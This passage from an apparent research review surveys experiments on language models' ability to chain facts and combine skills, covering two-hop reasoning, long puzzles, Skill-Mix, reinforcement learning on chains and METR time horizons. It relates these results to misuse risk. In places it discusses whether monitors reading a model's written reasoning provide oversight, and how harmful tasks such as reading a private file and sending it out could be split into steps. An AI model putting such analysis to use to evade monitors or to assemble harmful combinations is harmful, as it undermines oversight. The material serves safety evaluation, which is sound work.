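The gap shrinks as models get larger, but by less and less. It did not shrink between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This levelling-off is some of the best evidence for a lasting weakness in composition, although it comes from standard models that answer immediately. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their thinking before they answer, had smaller gaps, even with only 2,000 tokens of thinking.

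When a question is about real people or books, a model may have already read the combined answer and only need to remember it. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

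All four models tested, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts and usually answered the combined question correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although their training had included hundreds of other combined questions with direct answers. The researchers tried two ways to help one of the models, Llama 3 8B, but neither worked. In one, they forced it to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, because a model cannot use a fact stored in a late layer to look up one stored in an earlier layer. In the other, they rewarded it for representing the linking person, Hay, partway through its calculation.

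However, the failure depended heavily on how the model had encountered the facts. Llama 3 8B could answer some questions directly if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered about 64%, so it combined them successfully roughly three times in ten.

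Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns one representation of Hay as an answer and another as the subject of a question. If the model doesn't write the name down, it has to use the first representation where it needs the second. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it like any other word.

A model that can join facts only by writing out the steps can still combine them dangerously, but a monitor can read those steps. Balesni and colleagues warn against relying on this weakness for oversight because their results changed so much with the experimental set-up. They recommend testing whether monitors catch agents carrying out realistic harmful tasks.

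### Predicting which pairs will fail

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Concept Search* that they could predict which combinations a model can handle from how it represents each part, without testing the combinations themselves. An average gap can't be used to tell which combinations these are.

A language model represents concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. Lu and colleagues propose that two concepts with similar directions interfere when the model uses them together. They measure this interference with a quantity proportional to |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the directions. It is zero when the directions are at right angles and largest when they lie along the same line.

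They first tested the idea on very small transformers trained to follow commands such as "jump twice", and then on three open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one test they selected questions for which the model knew both parts, such as the author of *1984* and George Orwell's year of birth. They used the angle between the model's representations of the two parts to predict whether it could give the birth year of the author of *1984*. When they grouped Llama-3.2-3B's questions by interference, as measured by this angle, the correlation between a group's interference and its accuracy was −0.855. The other two models showed a similar pattern. The method also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages, except in Chinese for one model.

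Correlations between groups are usually stronger than correlations between single questions, so the measure is better at ranking combinations than at predicting individual cases. Lu and colleagues also did not test reasoning models, which may avoid the interference by writing out the first answer. Even so, the result weakens the idea that poor composition protects uniformly against dangerous combinations. A model that fails at 40% of pairs may still be reliable at a particular dangerous pair, and an attacker needs only one pair that works. Lu and colleagues designed the method to find a model's weak points, but a developer could also use it to find the combinations a model probably handles well and check those for danger first.

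Lu and colleagues expect larger models to have more room to keep concepts apart. If interference is the main cause of the gap, the gap should shrink as models get wider, though the Llama 3 results suggest that added width alone may help less and less.

### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models had a limit of their own. They tested models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

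On easy puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved almost none of the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, it began to write less reasoning, although it was well under its output limit. Models that were given the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and only had to follow it, still failed at about the same puzzle size.

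Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper with three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple researchers had counted these cases as model failures. They removed the cases in a revised version and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

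The second objection was that the models ran out of space. A model might stop partway through a long list of moves, explaining that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit has room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. However, most models failed by nine disks, where the list would take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts that this is well short of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A lack of space does not explain an illegal move that early.

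Lawsen also asked the models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Several models succeeded nearly every time, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Running such a program produces all 32,767 moves. Lawsen did not run enough trials for a precise success rate, but the result suggests that the models probably understood the puzzle and could not write out every move without a mistake.

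Ordinary error compounding could account for much of the apparent collapse. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so success can fall sharply even if the error rate per move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and almost none with nine. If every move has the same chance of being right, the eight-disk result implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. The same accuracy would give a success rate of about 3% with nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues sampled 25 attempts at each size, and at that success rate all 25 would fail about 43% of the time.

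It does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. It also solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly, yet went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Both explanations imply that the number of steps, k, is not enough to predict whether a model can complete a dangerous combination. The combination's familiarity and the number of choices at each step also matter.

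### Carrying out a plan that the model already has

Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi results as failures of execution, since the models began with the right plan and then made mistakes carrying it out. Their running-sum task supports this interpretation. The prompt gives the word to look up at each turn, so the model doesn't have to plan, yet even the best model soon made errors when it didn't write out its reasoning.

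The researchers also tested each part of the task separately. The model looked up single numbers and added two numbers almost perfectly over many turns. When the researchers supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep a running total, its accuracy declined slowly. Accuracy declined faster when the model also had to look up each number. The difficulty therefore came from keeping track of a changing total while doing something else, which is close to what a low c would produce.

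Much of the remaining decline occurred because earlier mistakes in the record made further mistakes more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they tend to follow a record full of errors with another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their record was correct, which suggests that increasing model size can largely eliminate the decline caused by length alone, but not self-conditioning.

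Of the remedies tested, hiding all but the most recent turns helped a great deal, although this suits only tasks in which the distant past does not matter. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only a little. Telling a model to check its previous total gave mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new errors. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family did not self-condition at all, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training may reward success instead of consistency with earlier text, or they may work out each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

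Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because it is often hard to tell which step was the first mistake.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not add more than about six numbers from the dictionary. The next table shows the longest list that each of four reasoning models from 2025 could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate per step that would produce that result if errors were independent.

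| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 managed about five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet. A test of single additions would hardly detect this difference, because both models would score above 99.9%. A transformer could in principle add many numbers at once instead of working in order, so the researchers repeated the test with multiplication of 2×2 matrices, which is believed to require sequential work. Even the largest models could not multiply two matrices without reasoning, but they could handle much longer chains with it. Sinha and colleagues describe all of these findings as facts about current models that might change with training, not as inherent properties of transformers.

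### Longer chains in current agents

Late-2026 models still perform worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for Blender, a 3D modelling tool, that simulate chain-reaction machines. A ball might roll down a ramp, knock over a row of dominoes and tip a seesaw. In one task, the machines had 4 to 13 stages, each of which had to set off the next. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored every stage and every handover between stages out of ten.

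Scores fell steadily as the number of stages rose. GPT-6 Astra used alone and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold each scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage machines as on short ones. The score is an average per stage, and compounding failures alone would not lower it that much. If each stage had the same chance of working in any machine, the first four stages of a 13-stage machine would do as well as a four-stage machine, so the long machine would score at least 4/13, or 31%, as much even if no later stage worked. Individual stages therefore seem to work less often in longer machines, perhaps because the model has to fit more parts together in space.

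Scaffolds raised scores substantially. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.47 out of ten alone, even after the researchers had its programs repaired so that more would run, and 5.25 in the Codex CLI scaffold. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 1.84 to 4.08 in Claude Code. The score of GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI also fell the least as machines got longer. This system may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to build the task's reference animations. Two other recent models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, scored 0.00 without a scaffold, although most of their repaired programs ran.

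### Exact answers, forbidden tools and harmless tasks

Most of these experiments count an answer as correct only if every digit, fact or move is right. Some dangerous tasks require the same precision. For example, a program that exploits a software flaw may fail because of one wrong character. Other dangerous tasks tolerate far more error, and a scam email can succeed despite a clumsy sentence. Dziri and colleagues recommended using transformers for tasks in which an approximate answer is good enough, so their results are little evidence about dangers that tolerate errors.

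Shojaee and colleagues ban tools deliberately. They compare the ban to a mathematics exam in which students must work by hand, because the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the students understand. This makes sense for a study of reasoning, but people who misuse a model have no reason to withhold tools from it. Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Lawsen's test partly answers this, since the same kind of model that failed to list 255 moves could write a program to produce 32,767 moves.

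The Tower of Hanoi results also concern tasks with hundreds of steps, while many dangerous combinations may need only a few. At DeepSeek-R1's implied accuracy of 99.3% per move, a four-step task would succeed about 97% of the time. The two-fact experiments are closer in length to such combinations, but their clearest failures occur when the model is not allowed to write anything down.

None of the tasks contains anything dangerous, either, so the experiments cannot show whether dangerous combinations are harder or easier for a model than the ones tested. Lu and colleagues' measure of interference could help answer this, but they applied it only to harmless facts and commands.

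## Experiments in which models combine skills they never saw together

GPT-4 often failed at multiplication in Dziri and colleagues' experiments, but it did well on a different kind of composition in the same year. In Skill-Mix, it sometimes wrote short texts that used five or six language skills in combinations it had probably never seen. Later experiments controlled the training data, so they give a better idea of what a model must see before it can combine skills in new ways.

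### Skill-Mix and GPT-4

Yu and colleagues took their 101 skills from Wikipedia and from textbooks on subjects such as logic and rhetoric. They also chose 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling, that people seldom write about. For each question they drew k skills and one topic at random and gave the model a definition and an example of each skill. They asked for a text of at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence had to contain more than one skill. One question asked for a text about duelling with four skills, including metaphor and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground, and who could lose only because the ground was uneven.

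GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded the texts. Each text earned one point for each skill it used correctly, and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. The researchers collected three texts for each combination and counted only the best. The table shows how often that text earned full marks from GPT-4.

| Skills (k) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
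|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 graded its own answers here, and scores depended heavily on which model did the grading. LLaMA-2 gave LLaMA-2-70B-Chat full marks on 47% of three-skill questions, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on only 2%. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 to be the more accurate grader. Under both graders, GPT-4 scored higher than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on questions with three or more skills.

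GPT-4's scores fall as k, the number of requested skills, rises, but they would fall even if combining skills added no difficulty. At k = 5, its best answers showed 86% of the requested skills on average. If each skill succeeded independently, all five would appear 0.86^5 = 47% of the time. GPT-4 earned full marks only 36% of the time, so its success fell slightly faster than it would have if the skills were independent.

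Part of the difference comes from counting only the best of three texts. If a model has a 70% chance of showing each skill in a single text, its best text would show 86% of the five skills on average, but all five only 41% of the time. The next table repeats both calculations for each k, ignoring the marks for topic, sense and length.

| Skills (k) | Average share of skills shown | Simple prediction | Prediction for best of three | Actual full marks |
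|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 66% | 68% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 41% | 36% |
| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations for each number of skills, so chance alone could move a score by about five points either way. Within that margin, the results are consistent with GPT-4 showing each skill about 70% of the time, whether the question asks for three skills or six. GPT-4 had little or no extra difficulty combining skills used side by side.

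### Whether the combinations were new

GPT-4 might still have been imitating texts that it had read. To estimate how many of the combinations could have appeared in its training data, Yu and colleagues measured how common the skills and topics were in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. They used a stricter version of the test that left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned it by name. Each remaining skill appeared, on average, in at most 1.44% of the text and each topic in at most 0.22%, and the collection had at most 50 billion sentences. A particular set of five skills and a topic should therefore appear about

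0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × (5 × 10^10) ≈ 0.07 times.

At most about 7% of the possible combinations can then have appeared in the collection. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had appeared, at least 5 percentage points, or about two-fifths of its successes, must have come from new combinations. Yu and colleagues put the share at more than a third. With six skills, at most 0.1% of combinations can have appeared and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes were on new combinations.

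The calculation multiplies the frequencies of the skills, which is correct only if they occur independently. If some skills often appear together, as techniques of argument might, their combinations would be more common than the calculation predicts. Yu and colleagues checked for independence only in pairs, because larger sets take too much computing. If sets of five were 1.8 times as common as they estimated, or GPT-4's training text were 1.8 times as large as RedPajama, the calculation would no longer guarantee any new combinations at k = 5. For the same to be true at k = 6, the estimate would have to be about 80 times too low.

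The number of successes is also small. Yu and colleagues say the stricter score covers only combinations without a common skill. About 39 of every 100 random combinations qualify at k = 5 and about 32 at k = 6, so the scores of 12% and 8% probably represent about five and three successes. Five successes in 39 could easily occur even if the true rate were 7%. Three in 32 is far more than a rate of 0.1% would produce, so the result at k = 6 is the stronger evidence.

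### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao and colleagues could be more certain which combinations were new because they chose the training examples themselves. They divided the 101 skills into 53 literary and rhetorical skills and 48 others in areas such as logic, common sense and physical knowledge. They then gave smaller models extra training on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, but the texts with two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical ones. The extra training therefore contained no combinations of the other 48, although the models' original training may have.

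The table shows how often Llama-2-13B-Chat earned full marks when it had to combine those 48 skills.

| Extra training texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills each | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills each | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

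Training on single skills greatly improved the model's use of them but left its score on three skills almost unchanged. If the skills were independent, 87% success on each would have given about 66% on all three, so this model had a separate difficulty with combining them. Training on examples of combinations reduced that difficulty. The model learned to combine skills from examples using metaphors and other figures of speech, and it applied what it had learned to logic and physics. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved from 8% to 49% on three skills. The gains remained when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the grader, so they did not come from GPT-4 favouring models it had helped to train.

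The score for five skills stayed at 2%, but the answers contained 60% of the requested skills on average. If each skill appeared independently at that rate, all five would appear together only 8% of the time. Much of the failure with five skills therefore comes from the compounded chance of missing each one, which better individual skills would reduce.

These results imply that a developer who trains a model on harmless combinations may also improve its ability to make harmful ones, even if the training data contains none. One of these models generated the sushi master's scam email.

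Training cannot cover every combination of skills, so it matters how many a model needs before it can handle the rest. *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) studied this in simple neural networks, much smaller than language models. The researchers built each task by adding together a few modules from a fixed set, trained a network on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest. Success on the unseen tasks rose with the size of the network and the number of training tasks. The number of training tasks a network needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

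Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task would take exponentially more neurons. So for this type of task, the architecture does not limit the number of combinations.

The networks still failed if a module never appeared in training, or if one group of modules never appeared with any module outside the group. But two modules did not have to appear together, as long as other combinations linked them. If language models behave similarly, keeping texts on two subjects separate would not be enough to stop a model from combining them, because other subjects could provide the link. The comparison with language models is loose, however, because the modules in these tasks were added together, like skills side by side in Skill-Mix, and no module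 took another's result as input.

### Reinforcement learning on short chains

The clearest improvements in chaining skills come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training can teach a model to chain skills it already has.

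The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters. One, for example, removes adjacent repeated characters, so "aab" becomes "ab". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not work out what they did from their names or its earlier training. The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on either single functions or pairs, in which the second function works on the output of the first. The final test used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

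After training on single functions, the model got about 90% of single functions right, under 25% of pairs, and almost no chains of three or more. After training on pairs, it solved 64% of new pairs. It also solved about 30% of three-function chains and 15% of four-function chains, although it had practised neither. Success kept falling with length, to about 2% for six functions.

The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of three-function chains. The mistakes on three-function chains suggest why. The model usually ignored a function or misunderstood the order unless it had been trained on pairs with reinforcement learning. After that training, it no longer ignored functions, and most remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

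The benefits of reinforcement learning on string chains also carried over to Countdown, a different problem in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned Countdown's basic operations, but a model without them failed completely.

The steep fall with length may reflect the difficulty of editing strings more than the difficulty of chaining. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested models that predict what a program does as it runs. It used the same kind of string functions, keeping only those that the model got right at least 90% of the time alone. Accuracy averaged 95.3% on single functions, 75% on chains of two and 25% on chains of five. If errors were independent, accuracy on chains of five would have been about 79%. But the model made no mistakes on five-function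 chains involving other kinds of data, such as numbers, lists and sets. That test had only ten problems for each of seven kinds of data, but it suggests that the model can handle five steps when the individual operations are easier for it. Language models read tokens instead of single letters, which may make letter-by-letter changes unusually hard.

Other experiments also suggest that practising skills separately is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills through reinforcement learning, often scoring above 69% on each, but mostly failed problems that required both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences of operations,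 while training on sequences improved both. They attribute this partly to the intermediate states in a sequence, which a model may never encounter when it practises one operation at a time.

Training on short combinations can also help models with longer ones in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%.

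Researchers disagree about how much a model must already know about combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning improved a model's results on these chains if earlier training had included some two-part examples, but made no difference otherwise, even though the model could do each part. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started training with pairs, some of which their model could probably already solve, while a model that starts with longer chains may never produce a correct answer for the training to strengthen.

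Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning adds any ability or only makes a model choose its best answers more often. If it only did the latter, a model without this training should catch up given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues found this happened on easy problems but not hard ones. On five-function chains, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in an artificial symbol-rewriting system, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen. Such training could therefore matter more for an attacker who can retry than single-attempt success rates suggest.

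### Mixed skills in current models

Models have improved a lot since Skill-Mix, and in a newer test from some of the same research group, each skill depends on the last. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced this test, Skill²-Bench, which covers 558 skills in nine areas, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task has 2 to 10 steps, and neighbouring steps always come from different areas. For example, a model might derive a quantity, use it to plan a schedule and then use the schedule to find information in a table.

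The researchers also gave the models multi-step questions that used one skill throughout, to separate the difficulty of switching between skills from the difficulty of the skills themselves. The table gives average accuracy per step in five areas where a program can mark the answers.

| Model | One skill | Mixed skills | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 93% |
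| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% | 40.9% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 56% |

Every model lost some accuracy when the skills changed, but the strongest kept over 90% of their original accuracy, while the weakest kept little more than half. Models that were better at individual skills were also better at switching between them, as the delay account predicts. A small permanent loss is still possible, because even the three strongest models lost four to five percentage points.

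The most common mistake was to keep using the previous step's skill. After a geometry problem, for example, one model answered a creative writing request with a short number. When the strongest models chose the wrong skill for a step, their accuracy on that step fell by about half.

Training can also reduce this problem. He, Yang and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for planning the right sequence of skills as well as for correct answers. Its overall score rose from 34.4% to 68.4%, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 70.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks raised the score only to 58.8%. The researchers generated the training and test tasks in the same way, so the small model may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

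### Why models succeed on some tests and fail on others

These results do not contradict the failures on multiplication and long puzzles, because the tests make different demands. One difference is that Skill-Mix tests *breadth*, the number of skills used side by side, while long multiplication tests *depth*, the number of steps that depend on one another.

Deeper nesting seems to make problems harder even when the number of operations is the same. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed a model as it learned Countdown. It mastered solutions with separate parts, like (a + b) × (c + d), before solutions whose operations must be done one after another, like a + (b × (c − d)). He, Li and colleagues found that tasks combining separate parts with sequential steps were the hardest. When a model had to work through several branches and then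 merge their results, accuracy dropped sharply as the tasks grew, even after training on complete tasks.

Depth is much less of a problem if the model can write down intermediate results. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this by teaching small models simple operations separately, such as shifting the digits of a number to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. The researchers stored each operation as a short block of learned numbers that they could insert into a prompt. When the models had to apply two operations at once, their average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they applied the first operation, wrote down the result and then applied the second in a separate call, their average accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

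Those failures also depended on the particular blocks. A block that had practised with a fixed partner worked with it about 95% to 98% of the time. When the researchers replaced the partner with another block that had learned the same operation equally well, accuracy fell to 12.7% in one model and 0.5% in another. Knowing that a model has two skills is therefore not enough to predict whether it can combine them in one step.

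This finding also qualifies a more encouraging result reported in *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), that skills learned separately in this way could work together without joint training, both in digit operations and in Skill-Mix. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated the digit experiment and found accuracy of 44% to 90% with the operations in one order but only about 13% in the other. An average over both orders would hide this difference.

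A scaffold can extend the benefit of separate steps to very long tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model on short tasks, with and without a scaffold, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Their scaffold keeps the full material outside the prompt, and the model writes code that divides the material into pieces, sends each to a fresh model call and combines the answers. Scores on the long tasks closely followed scores on the short ones when the model used this scaffold, and improved less when it didn't.

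Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each call receiving a piece about as long and difficult as those the model has practised on, even when the whole task is larger than anything in training. The scaffold in effect replaces some of the task's depth with breadth. The approach worked only if the model could find a suitable way to divide the task, and simpler scaffolds did poorly when every piece required careful reading.

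Grading also explains some of the disagreement. Unlike the multiplication tests, Skill²-Bench gives credit for each correct step. If a model gets 70% of steps right and its errors are independent, it will complete a five-step task without mistakes only 17% of the time and a ten-step task 3% of the time. Skill-Mix scores also depend on the grading. At k = 6, GPT-4 showed 84% of the skills on average but earned full marks on only 29% of the combinations. A researcher could describe either number as GPT-4's ability to combine six skills.

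The tests also differ in how much information they give the model. Skill-Mix names and defines every skill, so the model never has to work out which skills it needs. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of separate skills and of their combination. Success depended on whether the models identified the task as a combination and matched each skill to the right step.

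Agents have similar trouble with skill packages. *SkillNet* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models did clearly worse when they had to find and combine packages from a large library than when the researchers gave them the right ones, especially on hard tasks. Skill-Mix therefore probably overestimates how well a model would find and combine skills without guidance.

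### Which tests a dangerous combination resembles

Dangerous combinations differ in what they require of a model, so neither group of experiments applies to all of them. Writing a scam email resembles answering a Skill-Mix question because the request names the skills, the model uses them side by side, and the result can work even if one of them is weak. Poor composition offered little protection against this kind of danger even in 2023, when GPT-4 earned full marks on about half of four-skill combinations.

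Reading a private file and sending it over a network is a chain of only two steps, in which the second needs the result of the first. The file's contents remain available between the steps, so the task is closer to the two-call experiments, in which small models succeeded at least 88% of the time, than to the experiments in which they had to do everything at once. The same applies when a person divides a harmful project into short requests and carries the answers from one request to the next.

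Breaking into a computer network or carrying out a laboratory procedure is more like the tests that models fail. These tasks can have many steps that depend on one another, some of which must be exactly right, and the person asking may not know which skills to name. Models' weakness at combining skills could provide real protection in these tasks, although scaffolds and practice on shorter chains both reduce it. An intruder's agent can also see whether a command worked and try again, unlike a model doing multiplication without tools.

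Accidental harm also differs in that nobody names the skills or tools, so a dangerous combination occurs only if the model happens to choose it while doing something else. Current agents have difficulty choosing from large libraries, which makes any particular combination less likely. In the simple count, this difficulty lowers a, the chance of an attempt, more than s, the chance of success. Better selection would remove some of that protection, but it could also help a model avoid tools that a task does not need.

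## Long tasks across successive models, and what checking and retrying add

If poor composition only delays dangerous combinations, the tasks that models can finish should keep getting longer as models improve, but if it sets a permanent limit, that growth should level off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tracked this growth in models released since 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

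Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measure a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, not by its number of steps. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, although the model usually works several times faster.

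METR measures the human times in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the length of tasks that have no reliable human times. The professionals have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

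Each model then attempts every task several times inside a scaffold, and each attempt either passes or fails. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β was about 1.

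METR's tasks are a good test of depth because they are hard to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, would not count as a 1,000-hour task. In a typical long task, the model debugs a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so it has to use what it learned earlier.

### How fast time horizons have grown

In the first study, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and found the same rate over the whole period. But growth was faster in recent years, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

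| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she considered that forecast much too conservative. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do nearly every task in the collection, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that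 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

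The trend is more certain than any single horizon. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January collection that take eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only 5 and estimated the rest. METR later calculated that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A possible bias from stronger experts attempting the harder tasks remains untested. It would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

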